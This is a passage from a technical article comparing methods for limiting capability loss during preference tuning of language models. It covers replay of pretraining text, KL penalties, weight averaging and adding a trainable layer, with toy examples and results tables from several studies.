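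The two terms constrain different parts of the distribution. The pretraining term penalizes the forward KL divergence from general text, as pretraining does. The KL penalty uses the reverse divergence and is computed only on the model's responses to the training prompts.

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, $u$ and $v$, which both start at zero. Its chat answers improve as $u+v$ rises to 2, while its translations depend only on $v$ and get worse as $v$ moves away from zero. Training on chat moves both numbers equally, to $u=v=1$. A KL penalty on chat responses depends only on $u+v$, so it can't reduce $v$ without also reducing the improvement in chat. Replay adds a likelihood term on text that includes translations, which penalizes changes in $v$ directly, so training can move toward $u=2$ and $v=0$ and keep the whole improvement. Replay has this advantage only if the model can improve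 its chat answers without harming translation.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a link between divergence and forgetting. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate one produced by reinforcement learning, it had the same tradeoff between new accuracy and forgetting, so the distribution a model ends up with mattered more than the algorithm. These results don't show that a KL penalty is the best way to limit forgetting, because two models can have the same divergence on chat prompts and still produce very different translations, as in the example.

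### Replay in recent models

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar term in the reinforcement learning of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. The developers added a "PTX loss", named after the one in InstructGPT, but computed it on hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of a random sample of pretraining text. They wanted to prevent the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks. They report that the loss substantially improved generalization across domains, but their description of the algorithm includes neither the loss's weight nor a comparison with a run without it.

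Choosing samples by hand avoids much of the bad text that InstructGPT replayed, but it also narrows what the loss protects. The loss may therefore act more like a likelihood term on chosen responses than like replay of the whole pretraining distribution. This extra term is probably more important for Kimi K2 than it would be with a fixed reference model, because Kimi K2's objective penalizes the log-ratio to the model's own previous version, which changes during training. That penalty limits each update but does not directly limit how far the model drifts over the whole run.

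Replay is now common when developers continue training a model on a specialized subject, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defense against forgetting. But including the specialized data in pretraining still helped at every replay setting the paper tested, so replay during later training was not a substitute for it.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, report that replay can even improve performance on the new task. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data lowered the loss on held-out text from the new subject. In the best case, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss. For code, which was least like the web text, the figure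 was only 1.09. In a related experiment, replay stopped helping when three quarters of the new data had already appeared in pretraining.

The gains were smaller with Llama 3.1 8B. Replaying instruction data improved web navigation by up to 4.5 percent, and replaying web text while the model learned Basque improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2 percent. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so the researchers used similar public datasets, which suggests that outside developers can use replay without the original data. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning and measured performance on the new task, so they don't show that replay would preserve what a model knew before preference tuning.

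If a share $\rho$ of fine-tuning steps uses replayed text, training on the same amount of new data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so half replay doubles the number of steps. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a higher learning rate can make up for some of these extra steps. It trained tiny models, with 6 million parameters, on English and then on Spanish. Without replay, a high learning rate in the second stage caused a lot of forgetting, while a low one was slow. With replay, models could use a high learning rate and forget little, so they reached the same loss on Spanish in less time. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO was less sensitive to the learning rate with pretraining text than without it.

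Developers can also replay a model's own past correct solutions during training. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues described earlier, this reduced unrecovered loss for several Qwen and Llama models in both mathematics and coding. Unrecovered loss is the success on test prompts that a model loses during training and does not regain. Replaying these solutions helps a model keep solving similar problems, but they contain little of the general knowledge in pretraining text.

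### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, argue for a method that needs no pretraining text at all. After preference tuning, they average each parameter of the tuned model with the same parameter of the model from before tuning:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$

The main tests used OpenLLaMA 3B, whose pretraining data is public. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt and was then fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose over repeated rounds, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense accuracy rose and then fell. Averaging gave a better tradeoff between reward and retained ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added parameters.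 In a separate comparison using PPO, averaging also did much better than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

Averaging did better than replay on common sense and translation but worse on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues replayed up to about 400 million tokens of pretraining text, four times the amount of preference data. They suggest that this was too little to represent every ability, since it was only 0.03 percent of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues replayed up to ten times as much text as Lin and colleagues, if every example filled the model's context, and multiplied the gradient from that text by 27.8. The comparison with averaging is therefore stronger evidence against light replay than against replay in general.

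Averaging works partly because moving slightly back from an optimum loses little of the improvement. In the example with $u$ and $v$, suppose the chat improvement is greatest at $u+v=2$. Suppose also that the lost improvement grows with the square of the distance from that optimum, and the damage to translation grows with the square of the distance from the original weights. Setting $\alpha=0.75$ then gives up 6 percent of the chat improvement but removes 44 percent of the damage. But a stronger KL penalty could stop training at the same point, so this effect doesn't explain why averaging did better in the experiments.

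Lin and colleagues argue that the two models rely on partly different features and that an averaged model can use both sets, so its features are less likely to all fail at once. They prove this for a simplified classifier and expect the benefit to be largest in a network's early layers, where different tasks have more in common. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the language test scores improved. This is good support for treating layers differently, but it doesn't directly test whether diverse features caused the improvement.

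They then divided the network into three parts and gave each its own ratio, keeping the mean fixed. They chose the ratios that maximized the likelihood of responses sampled from the tuned model. On Zephyr 7B, a model tuned with DPO, a mean ratio of 0.2 raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. As they write the formula, this ratio gives the tuned model only a fifth of the weight, so it is surprising that the win rate didn't fall. The gains are fairly small, and without scores from before DPO it is hard to tell how much of the tax they removed.

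### Freezing the original layers

Another approach keeps the original parameters frozen and trains new ones. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, copy a model's first layer and insert the copy before the original. They set the copy's output weights to zero, so at first it passes its input through unchanged. They then train only the copy, using DPO.

The original model remains available, because the user can bypass the added layer. Users can also blend the two versions by combining their token scores before the softmax, with weight $\lambda$ on the tuned version and $1-\lambda$ on the original. At the level of whole responses, such a blend would give

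$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

For a model at the KL-regularized optimum, this is the same as training with $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$, so $\lambda=0.5$ is equivalent to doubling the KL penalty. Blending one token at a time only approximates this.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B at four values of $\lambda$.

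| $\lambda$ | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 5.4 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

Freezing most of the network did not prevent the loss in mathematics. At $\lambda=1$ every input passes through the trained layer, so the frozen layers receive different inputs and can produce very different outputs. In Raina's hybrid classifier, by contrast, the discriminative step could not change the generative model's probabilities. Blending did not clearly avoid the tradeoff either. At $\lambda=0.5$ the model had 43 percent of the improvement in chat and 47 percent of the loss in mathematics.

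Llama 3.1 8B did better. At $\lambda=1$ its mathematics score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 percent and its knowledge score barely changed, but at $\lambda=2$ its mathematics score fell to 54.7 percent. Because the two models responded differently, it is hard to recommend the method as a general protection. Zhu and colleagues didn't report these capability scores for ordinary DPO, so it is unclear whether training one layer preserved more than training all of them.

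### Capability, preference gain and cost

| Method and experiment | Capability kept | Preference gain given up | Extra data or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text in PPO, GPT-3 175B (Ouyang and colleagues) | With worked examples, all of the loss on SQuADv2 recovered and about three quarters on DROP and translation | Little change in human preferences | Eight pretraining examples per response, twice the training time |
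| KL penalty 100 times stronger, GPT-3 1.3B (Ouyang and colleagues) | DROP and SQuADv2 only partly recovered | Large fall in reward | No extra data |
| Weight averaging, Zephyr 7B (Lin and colleagues) | Reading +1.5 points and translation +0.7 compared with the tuned model | None, win rate rose by 1.2 points | Both sets of weights, plus samples from the tuned model to choose the ratios |
| One trained layer, Qwen2.5 7B (Zhu and colleagues) | Knowledge −1.0 point and mathematics −9.5 compared with the model before DPO | None on AlpacaEval 2 compared with full DPO, but worse second answers in conversations | One added layer, and about twice the computation per answer when blending |

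The rows in the table can't be ranked by their scores because the studies use different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues compare capability with the pretrained model, Lin and colleagues with the preference-tuned model, and Zhu and colleagues with the model just before DPO. The models, tests and training methods also differ. The OpenLLaMA experiments are the most useful for choosing between methods because they compare averaging with both replay and KL penalties on one model, though that model is small and old. None of the scores in the table measure calibration.

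On this evidence, averaging is the sensible first choice, because it takes little compute and developers can choose the ratio after training. Replay is better when developers know which abilities to protect and have suitable text, as the recovery on SQuADv2 suggests. Developers can also combine methods, as Ouyang and colleagues did by keeping the KL penalty alongside the pretraining term. Human ratings were poor both without the penalty and with $\beta=2$, and were best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02.
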